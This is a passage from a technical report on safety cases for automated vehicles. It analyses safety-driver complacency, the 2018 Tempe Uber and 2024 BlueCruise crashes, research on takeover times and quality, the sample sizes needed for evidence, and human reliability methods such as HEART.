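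Under ISO 21448, then, a developer has to identify the ways drivers can be expected to neglect the task, make them less likely by design, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An instruction in the owner's manual is a weak safeguard if people are known to ignore it.

### Why supervision gets worse as the machine gets better

Safety drivers sit in test vehicles to correct the automation's mistakes. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance written by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf at the British safety consultancy Adelard, explains why they may become less effective over time. A safety driver in a good vehicle seldom needs to act, so vigilance drops. The driver also knows, consciously or not, that real emergencies are rare, and so may take a sign of danger for a false alarm. A driver who does decide to act may have lost situation awareness by then and do the wrong thing.

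The US National Transportation Safety Board came to similar conclusions after reviewing the research for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Improving the automation therefore reduces both the number of failures and the chance that the supervisor catches each one.

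Whether people expect a hazard affects how well they detect one, even over fractions of a second. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. In one, half the clips contained a hazard, and participants reached 80% accuracy with less than half a second of video. In the other, only 1% contained a hazard, and participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The studies differed in other ways, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they cast doubt on a controllability rating based on tests of 20 volunteers who know that something is about to go wrong.

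Telling people to concentrate may not be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a health informatics case study in which the automation led operators into errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology.

Bloomfield and colleagues also point out a selection effect that would occur even if safety drivers never tired. Developers use safety drivers' interventions to find and fix dangerous behaviour, so the failures that remain tend to be the ones drivers find hard to detect or deal with.

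An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Over some distance, a test fleet has 900 easy dangerous failures, which drivers catch 99% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which they catch 60% of the time. The drivers miss 9 easy failures and 40 hard ones, or 4.9% of the total. Engineers then eliminate 95% of the easy failures and half of the hard ones, leaving 45 easy and 50 hard over the same distance. If drivers catch each kind as often as before, they now miss about 20 of the 95, or about 22%.

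The fleet is safer, with 20 missed failures instead of 49. But applying the old miss rate of 4.9% to the new total of 95 failures in a safety case would give an estimate of fewer than 5 missed. That is too low by a factor of more than four, even though the drivers are exactly as good as before. A success rate for safety drivers therefore goes out of date with each round of fixes.

### Tempe, 2018

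On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and one employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the recorded data and the cabin video.

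| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
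| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; system starts to withhold braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Braking still withheld | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; system starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
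| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had consistently classified as one.

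Once a collision was imminent, the design relied on the operator. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so if avoiding a collision needed more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, the car withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no alert when that second began. If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash by the end of the second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the pause took up 1 of the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

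The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. Even an attentive operator might have spent part of that time waiting to see whether the car would brake, since Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent.

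On paper she was a good safety driver. She had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and won an award for her performance. The training covered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so Uber had foreseen the hazard its software handled badly.

Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. A second employee in the car logged unusual events on a tablet until autumn 2017, when Uber switched to one operator, who had to do both jobs, so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019). Cameras recorded Uber's operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.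 Uber should have concluded from this that it was unsafe to assume operators would watch the road.

Uber had no formal safety plan, but NTSB identified the assumption behind its approach. As a safety-case claim, it would read "An attentive operator will recognise a hazard and take control in time." This may well have been true, but the approach also assumed that the operator would be watching when she had to take control, and that assumption failed. Uber needed evidence for it, which its own cameras could have provided.

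Several other decisions depended on the same claim. Uber accepted poor prediction of pedestrians' paths, the one-second pause and the lack of hard braking to soften a crash. It also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A safety case might cite the operator as the mitigation for each of these weaknesses in a separate branch, and each branch might look acceptable, but all the branches fail together if the operator looks at a phone.

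The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency contributed. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. Even perfect compliance with ISO 26262 might not have prevented it.

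### San Antonio, 2024

Uber's operator was an employee, but the supervisor of a Level 2 system is whoever bought or borrowed the car. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. At about 120 km/h it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing its driver. The Ford's data showed no braking or evasive steering by either the driver or the car.

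An attentive driver could probably have coped. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at that speed. The driver of a Chevrolet further ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes. This situation might well have received a good rating in a controllability trial with attentive drivers.

Ford checked attention with a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's gaze. The system issued a warning if the driver looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, and any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore alternate 4.9 seconds looking at the screen with 0.2 seconds looking at the road, and never get a warning despite looking away 96% of the time.

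The driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. Warnings came 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. NTSB's analysis found that in the last 5 seconds the driver alternated between the screen and the road, looking at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and at the road for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The system rated the driver as attentive throughout and gave no more warnings. In a simulator study of manual driving that NTSB cites, drivers needed an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking back at the road, much longer than any of the San Antonio driver's looks at the road.

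The claim "driver monitoring ensures that the driver is watching the road" failed. Ford's system could support only the weaker claim that the driver would get a warning after looking away for 5 continuous seconds. A safety case that treats the two claims as equivalent takes credit for supervision that may not be happening.

The Ford needed that supervision because its adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph (105 km/h), where false detections could make the car brake for a sign or a bridge. Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph (129 km/h). Ford also told NTSB that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking to react to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. At these speeds, the driver was therefore almost the only protection against hitting a stopped car at night. The owner's manual did not specifically say that the cruise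 control would not slow for stopped cars.

A second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, exposed a different gap in the monitoring. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a stopped car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of both. The monitoring system recorded the Ford's driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last 5 seconds, but a photograph from the same camera shows what looks like a phone in her hand at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a volunteer stare at a phone in the same position, the system recorded the volunteer as looking at the road.

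She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit. Ford had not designed its monitoring system to detect impairment, and the car let her use the hands-free mode. A controllability rating that assumes a law-abiding driver in a fit state does not apply to her.

The NTSB recommended that Ford change its driver monitoring to detect short distractions that add up over time, and to distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also recommended that the US road safety regulator require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems.

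### Can supervised testing be safe?

Companies that test on public roads can reply that Tempe was a failure of management. Like a shipping company, they can select, train and supervise the people they rely on. The finding that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react supports this reply, because the task was within a person's ability.

Uber's record before the crash is weaker support. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. The American death rate is only a little over one per 100 million miles, so a fleet could drive that far without a death even if its supervisors were no use. Uber's test cars were also in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. The crash count doesn't show how often the operators needed to act or how often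 they did.

Uber's changes after the crash are better evidence of what adequate supervision involves. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two operators, and the one in the driver's seat no longer had to log events. A camera system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift and expanded its training on distraction. The NTSB concluded, cautiously, that adding a second operator and live monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight.

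These measures deal with a driver who stops watching. They do less about the selection effect, because an attentive driver may still not recognise a subtle error in time. To claim credit for safety drivers, a developer should record every occasion when the car needed correcting, including those the driver missed and engineers later found in the data. The share that drivers caught is the evidence for the claim, and the developer has to measure it again as the software changes.

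Uber also reduced how much it relied on the operators, which makes a claim about them easier to support because their mistakes are less likely to cause a crash. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped withholding its own, and tested at no more than 25 mph, from which a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without the operator's help.

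## How fast and how well do people take over?

Uber's operator was supposed to watch the road the whole time, but a Level 3 driver may look away. A safety case for a Level 3 car therefore needs evidence of how long people take to put down a tablet and resume driving, and of how well they then drive. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on this. The main takeover times they report range from less than a second to about 40 seconds, partly because they timed different things.

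### Several clocks in one takeover

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the steps separately. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator without a moving base and had them travel along a simulated autobahn at 120 km/h. One group drove manually and another monitored the automation. The other two read newspaper articles or played Tetris on a tablet. The researchers chose Tetris because people find it hard to stop. Each person met five takeover situations. These are the results for the most distracted drivers:

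| Step | Time after the request by which 90% of drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Look at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Kuehn and colleagues used looks at the mirror and speedometer as signs of situation awareness. These signs are imperfect, since a driver may understand the traffic without knowing the car's exact speed. The manual drivers also took time to make these checks. The distracted drivers made them up to 5 seconds later than the manual drivers, so automation and distraction account for only part of the 12 to 15 seconds.

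The motorway car from earlier gives its driver 12 seconds, and the lane change takes 4 of them, so the driver must take over within 8. On these figures, about nine drivers in ten would manage that, many with almost no time to spare, and some would start to change lanes before checking a mirror. UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, a summary from the German insurers' research body where Kuehn works, adds that drivers differed greatly and that some had collisions or critical situations after taking over, though to a similar extent as in manual driving.

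### Why one source gives 3 seconds and another 40

The most widely used short figure for takeover time is an average of 2.72 seconds. It comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The measurement ended when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button, whether or not that was the right thing to do.

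Bloomfield and colleagues write that the literature suggests a time buffer of 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover, citing *Take-over requests for automated driving* (Melcher, Rauh and colleagues, 2015). In that simulator study, 44 drivers played a quiz on a phone while the car approached roadworks. The takeover request came 10 seconds before the roadworks, and the car slowed down in the meantime. Drivers responded in 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, with an average of about 3.5. Ten seconds was therefore enough for these drivers, although around 30% would have liked longer. Because every driver had the same 10 seconds, the study can't show whether 8 would have been enough.

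The longest figure, which the York guidance repeats as "around 35 seconds", is the time steering takes to settle. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. All had more than ten years' driving experience and had used the simulator before. The automation switched itself off either every six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. For the next minute, the researchers measured the car's position in its lane and the driver's small steering corrections in 5-second blocks.

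The drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then a great many, and their steering steadied after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers whom the system had detected looking away also moved their eyes erratically for up to 40 seconds. The experiment included no fully manual drives, so it is hard to say how far this steering fell short of normal or whether it would have caused a crash on a real road.

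All three figures could describe the same driver, who touches the brake after 3 seconds, feels comfortable with 10 seconds to take over, and steers smoothly after 40. But they support different claims in a safety case. The first is evidence that drivers respond, the second helps a designer choose when to issue the request, and the third helps determine what the driver can be expected to do next. If a route requires a takeover at roadworks and then a difficult merge 20 seconds later, the driver may not yet be steering smoothly at the merge.

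Even the short takeover times are not all comparable, because researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions. Some researchers say it starts when the driver physically takes hold of the controls. Others wait for a deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, partly because the time people need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations.

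### What makes people slower

Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled compared two conditions directly, which gives a fair idea of cause and effect. The average differences were:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task* | +1.19 seconds |
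| Other traffic, rather than none* | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task with the hands free, rather than no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 seconds |

The rows with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies each.

Drivers who have plenty of time check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so their response times partly reflect what they choose to do, not just how fast they can act. The slowest average in the meta-analysis, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown. A slow response is therefore not always a bad one, and a developer who adds 5 seconds to the time budget should expect drivers to use some of it. Liang and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

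Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in studies that compared people aged about 20 with those aged about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious, and so take over promptly when they could have waited. The team would like to see studies of drivers over 80.

The evidence on how traffic affects takeover time is less settled than the table implies. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer with other vehicles around, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated*, which covers 51 studies, reports shorter times with higher traffic volumes. Dense traffic gives drivers more to check, which presumably slows them, but it may also make a situation feel urgent, so both findings could be right in different experiments. A developer should test with the traffic that the car will meet rather than adjust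 a figure from an empty road.

Fatigue is the largest gap in these figures. Closing one's eyes in a simulator for a few minutes does not reproduce sleep, and Zhang and colleagues had to leave drowsiness out of their analysis because researchers often had not recorded it. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, reviews research on both takeover time and the driving that follows. It lists the time budget, repeated takeovers, handheld tasks and failures without a warning as significant influences on takeover time. Fatigue and alcohol appear only in its longer list of influences on control afterwards. A tired driver may well take the wheel as fast as anyone else and then drive badly, which a trial that only times the response would not detect.

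### Quick responses that end in a crash

Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the car after responding. Researchers measure how hard the driver brakes or swerves, whether the car hits anything, and the lowest time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it.

In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) studied 89 drivers in a moving simulator who typed text and searched the internet on the car's built-in screen. After about 26 minutes of automated driving, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed roadworks. A convoy was overtaking in the next lane, so drivers could avoid a crash only by braking hard. The researchers had sorted the drivers into three groups, mainly by how long they looked away from the road at a time.

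The groups did not differ significantly in how soon they looked up or put their hands on the wheel, which took 1.1 seconds on average. But the drivers who had looked away longest braked after 2.3 seconds, and 9 of 20 (45%) crashed, while those who had looked away least braked after 1.6 seconds, and 5 of 33 (15%) crashed. These groups are small, so the exact crash rates are uncertain. A trial that measured only how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel would have made the two groups look equally safe.

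Zhang and colleagues point to several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard, so they do not think designers should aim simply for a low average takeover time. For goal H4 in the motorway argument, the useful result is the share of drivers who complete the lane change without forcing another vehicle to brake, and few of the figures quoted so far measure anything like that.

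McDonald and colleagues found that people respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving, but later. Good models already exist of how drivers brake and steer in emergencies, so developers can start from those.

### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to act.

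*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) directly compares takeovers on the road with takeovers in a simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla with Autopilot on British motorways, and 26 drove a simulator. Both groups received spoken requests to resume control when they felt it was safe.

| | Motorway | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 12 | 26 |
| Median takeover time | 3.08 seconds | 4.56 seconds |
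| Slowest | 15.41 seconds | 25.75 seconds |

The simulator seems to have made people slower to take over, which would make its results cautious. But drivers in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen, while those in the Tesla could press the brake or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra training for insurance purposes.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators are valid for comparing conditions, though not for exact times. They cite a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of takeover times, but they sorted each set from fastest to slowest before calculating it. Any two sorted lists with mostly short times and a few long ones will correlate strongly, so the figure shows little more than that the two distributions have a similar shape.

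Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slower ones, so the average driver is a poor guide to the slow ones. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton want designers to consider the whole range. Among only 12 drivers on the motorway, one takeover took five times as long as the median. The drivers were under no pressure to hurry, but they knew that another request would always come within 45 seconds.

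Expecting a request makes people faster, and volunteers nearly always expect one. In a simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), which gave people 7 seconds to take over, the request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. People couldn't predict the exact moment, but they knew the request would come within a minute, whereas an owner might drive for weeks without one. The second-takeover effect in the meta-analysis also suggests that people take over faster in experiments than owners would, because most of the studies tested each person more than once and their averages therefore include many people who had just practised.

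Some of the fastest figures come from test vehicles on public roads. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Eriksson and colleagues cite a similar figure from Google, 0.84 seconds over 272 events, and note that the drivers were professional test drivers. A manufacturer can't use times from people paid to watch the road as evidence of how quickly a customer who is answering e-mail would take over.

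*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent collection of takeovers by ordinary drivers. It covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, recorded in everyday use, mostly in North America. The drivers were supervising Level 2 systems and many took over without a request, so the data can't provide a takeover time in the usual sense. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the 5 seconds after disengagement than in the 5 seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, on average.

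The riskiest moment often comes after the transfer, partly because a car that is closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect. This timing doesn't show that the drivers caused the danger. A safety case that treats the takeover as complete when the automation disengages would end its analysis just before that moment. Wang and Zhou also found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act while the automation was still on, so the logged time of disengagement doesn't reliably show when the driver responded.

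The recordings come from cars fitted with equipment for openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts can add to their own vehicles. The owners of these cars may know more about automation than most drivers. Wang and Zhou describe the existing on-road and test-track studies with takeover requests as small and scripted, so good evidence about ordinary Level 3 users on real roads is scarce.

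### Do training and better warnings help?

People take over faster when they can hear or feel the warning. In the meta-analysis, sound or vibration cut the average takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request, although few studies tested this. People who are reading can easily miss a light on the dashboard.

Further refinements have done less to shorten takeover times. Melcher and colleagues tried showing the request on the driver's phone and adding a jerk of the brakes, and found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating where the hazard is had almost no effect, though they point out that such requests could still improve what the driver does next. In the review of 51 studies, however, head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, were associated with takeover times about 15% shorter.

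Whether the driver holds a tablet or mounts it may matter more than how the warning sounds. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not hold devices if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen instead. UDV also thinks that having nothing to put down would remove part of the delay. A car maker can offer films and e-mail only on the built-in screen, which the car can blank when it requests a takeover, but it cannot stop drivers from picking up a phone.

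The evidence for training is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues want drivers to be trained for takeovers, and the strongest support in their data is that people were about one second faster the second time. But those people had practised earlier in the same experiment, so this doesn't show that half an hour of instruction at a dealership would still help eight months later, or that it would reach a friend who borrows the car. To claim credit for training in a safety case, a developer would have to test people after a realistic gap.

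### Three thousand takeovers

Suppose a developer wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 takeovers fail, and runs a trial in which none do. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of a single success would be 0.999, and the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- After 60 takeovers, the chance of having seen no failure is 94%.
- After 1,000 takeovers, it is 37%.
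- After 3,000 takeovers, it is just under 5%.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 takeovers fail requires about 3,000 takeovers without a failure. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the same number. If one takeover fails, the trial needs roughly 4,700 takeovers in total, with no other failures. If 60 people, the number in Kuehn's study, all took over successfully, that would show only that fewer than about 1 in 20 fail, at the same confidence level.

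The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 4,556 participants, but they faced hundreds of different conditions, and the analysis uses the averages that each study reported. Those averages leave out people who never responded, because they have no takeover time, yet these are the most important failures to count in a safety case. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show how likely crashes are or what time budget is safe.

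Testing the same people repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. A developer could reach 3,000 takeovers by testing 100 people 30 times each. If 1 driver in 100 always fails, perhaps because of poor hearing, and everyone else always succeeds, the true failure rate is 1 in 100, ten times higher than claimed. But a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including no such driver, in which case the developer would see 3,000 perfect takeovers and draw the wrong conclusion. The calculation requires close to 3,000 different drivers who aren't expecting the request, tested in the conditions that the claim covers.

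Simulator laboratories are unlikely to manage that, but cars in service could. Wang and Zhou's collection already holds five times as many takeovers, though from only 364 drivers. A manufacturer could gather such records for a Level 3 car only after selling it, and would have to include every unanswered request and every takeover that ended in hard braking or a swerve.

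## How can human performance be given a probability?

A developer is unlikely to find 3,000 unsuspecting drivers to test before launch, but any calculation of the car's overall risk needs a human error probability for the takeover. Engineers have two main ways to get one. Human reliability analysis, which was developed in nuclear and process safety, estimates the probability from the steps of the task and the conditions in which people do it. The other approach uses takeover times to estimate how often drivers would exceed the time budget.

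### Adjusting a base rate

HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, guidance from an oil and gas industry group, gives two principles behind the first approach. People sometimes fail at any task, even in the best achievable conditions, and they fail more often in worse ones. An analyst therefore breaks the job into steps, assigns each a base error probability, and raises that probability for conditions such as stress or time pressure.

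One of the quicker methods is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe nine types of task, each with a base probability, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and then calculates:

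error probability = base probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

The part in square brackets appears once for each condition, and a result above 1 counts as 1. These conditions seem most relevant to a takeover:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| An important situation that is rare or new to the person | 17 |
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
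| Inexperience | 3 |
| Time of day (about 3 a.m. compared with 4 p.m.) | 2.4 |
| Each 24 hours of lost sleep | 1.2 |

The figure for lost sleep applies to a tired person who is still doing the job, not to a driver who has fallen asleep.

The proportions can matter more than the base rate. HFIDTC, a British defence research centre, reproduces an example in which an operator follows a procedure with some checking (HFIDTC, 2003). The base probability of error is 0.003, but it rises to 0.27, 90 times higher, after the analyst applies five conditions.

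### A takeover worked through HEART

In this example, the driver of the motorway car is answering e-mail when the takeover request comes. The base probabilities and multipliers below come from HEART, but the choice of steps and the proportions are invented.

| Step | Type of task and base probability | Condition and its effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request and look up | Routine, highly practised, rapid task: 0.02 | Distraction at 0.5 of its maximum: × 2.5 | 0.05 |
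| Work out what the traffic is doing | Fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention: 0.09 | Shortage of time at 0.1 of its maximum: × 2 | 0.18 |
| Steer into the next lane | Routine, highly practised, rapid task: 0.02 | Shortage of time at 0.1 of its maximum: × 2 | 0.04 |

The driver has to succeed at all three steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.82 × 0.96, or about 75%, so the takeover fails about 25% of the time.

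Another analyst might treat the whole takeover as one fairly simple, rapid task and apply both conditions to it, which gives a failure probability of 0.09 × 2.5 × 2, or 45%. A third might use HEART's task type for responding correctly to a system command when an automated supervisory system interprets the situation accurately, which sounds rather like a takeover request. The base probability for that type is 0.00002, so with the same two conditions the takeover fails once in 10,000 times.

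The third analyst's choice is hard to defend, because a tone and a message do not interpret the traffic for the driver. But all three analysts followed the method, and their answers still differ by a factor of up to 4,500. They should also check their copy of the task list, because several descriptions in HFIDTC's version are one row too high. The fairly simple task therefore appears beside 0.16, the value HPOG gives for a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill.

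### How well do such estimates match reality?

Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two other methods in the 1990s. Thirty practitioners, ten for each method, estimated the error probabilities of thirty tasks for which the researchers knew the true values. HFIDTC reports that the estimates of 23 of the 30 practitioners correlated significantly with the true values. The highest precision score for HEART was 76.67%. Precision in this field usually means the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, so even the best HEART user was off by more than a factor of ten on 7 of the 30 tasks.

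Correlation is a lenient test for a safety case, because a practitioner whose estimates were all ten times too low would still rank the tasks perfectly. That ranking could help a designer decide which step to improve, but the safety case could claim that 1 in 1,000 takeovers fail when the true figure is 1 in 100.

Analysts can also disagree with one another. HFIDTC notes that different people often use HEART differently, partly because they have little guidance on choosing task types and proportions. HPOG says that all methods in the field, even those that come with tables of data, require some expert judgement.

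Bell and Williams are more positive. They cite validation studies, including a comparison with simulator data from nuclear accident scenarios, and conclude that HEART's results broadly agree with known data and are as informative as those of more complicated methods. Williams has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the pair assessed about 25,000 papers and abstracts, of which 180 met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, some because they found new support and others because they found nothing to contradict the old value.

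Bell and Williams excluded studies that measured only reaction times, because converting a time into an error rate requires assumptions. The same rule would exclude much of the research on takeovers. The difference between response time and error rate may help explain an apparent conflict over age. HEART now rates people as about 16% less reliable at detection and recall tasks for every ten years of age, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time. Older drivers could respond just as quickly but miss more of what is around them.

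HEART is more reliable when an analyst uses it to compare two designs. If a mounted screen reduced the proportion for distraction from 0.5 to 0.2, the multiplier would fall from 2.5 to 1.6, and the estimated error rate for that step would fall by 36% whatever the base probability. The 36% still depends on the analyst's judgement about distraction, but a trial with a few dozen drivers could test that judgement.

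### From a control-room crew to a driver and a car

HEART treats each task largely in isolation, but nuclear researchers have also modelled how operators work together. In the Information, Decision and Action in Crew context model (IDAC), each operator takes in information, decides and acts as part of a crew, and "performance-shaping factors" such as fatigue and workload influence how they do so. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, examine how far these factors apply to a Level 3 car, treating the driver and the automation as the crew.

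They sort the factors into individual, situational and team groups, and look for a machine counterpart to each. The driver's fatigue corresponds to worn sensors or a shortage of computing power, experience to how thoroughly developers have trained and tested the software, and risk tolerance to the software's safety margins. Stress applies only to the driver.

Some factors apply directly to a takeover. Time load is the time available divided by the time needed, so a motorway driver who needs 9 of the 12 seconds has a ratio of 1.33, and the slower driver who needs 13 has 0.92. Other factors differ between a car and a control room. A nuclear crew has a leader, procedures and formal training. Correa-Jullian and colleagues expect most drivers to get no specific training, which makes their personal biases more important. It is also less clear who leads in a car, because the driver should be able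 to overrule it, but a safeguard against impaired drivers may require it to act without the driver's consent.

The 2024 paper contains no error probabilities, and its authors call their work the "first foundations" of a model. They plan to connect the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a probability that analysts can update with new evidence. *A human reliability analysis method based on STPA-IDAC and BN-SLIM*, a 2025 journal paper, describes such a network for Level 3 takeovers, with values from expert opinion and experimental data. Its authors work backwards from an error to find which factors contribute most.

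In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) began to collect data for their own network. Fifty people aged 19 to 39 each completed four simulated drives in which the car started to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. The car displayed a warning in two of the drives. Average trust was 4.66 out of 7 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the session to 28% afterwards.

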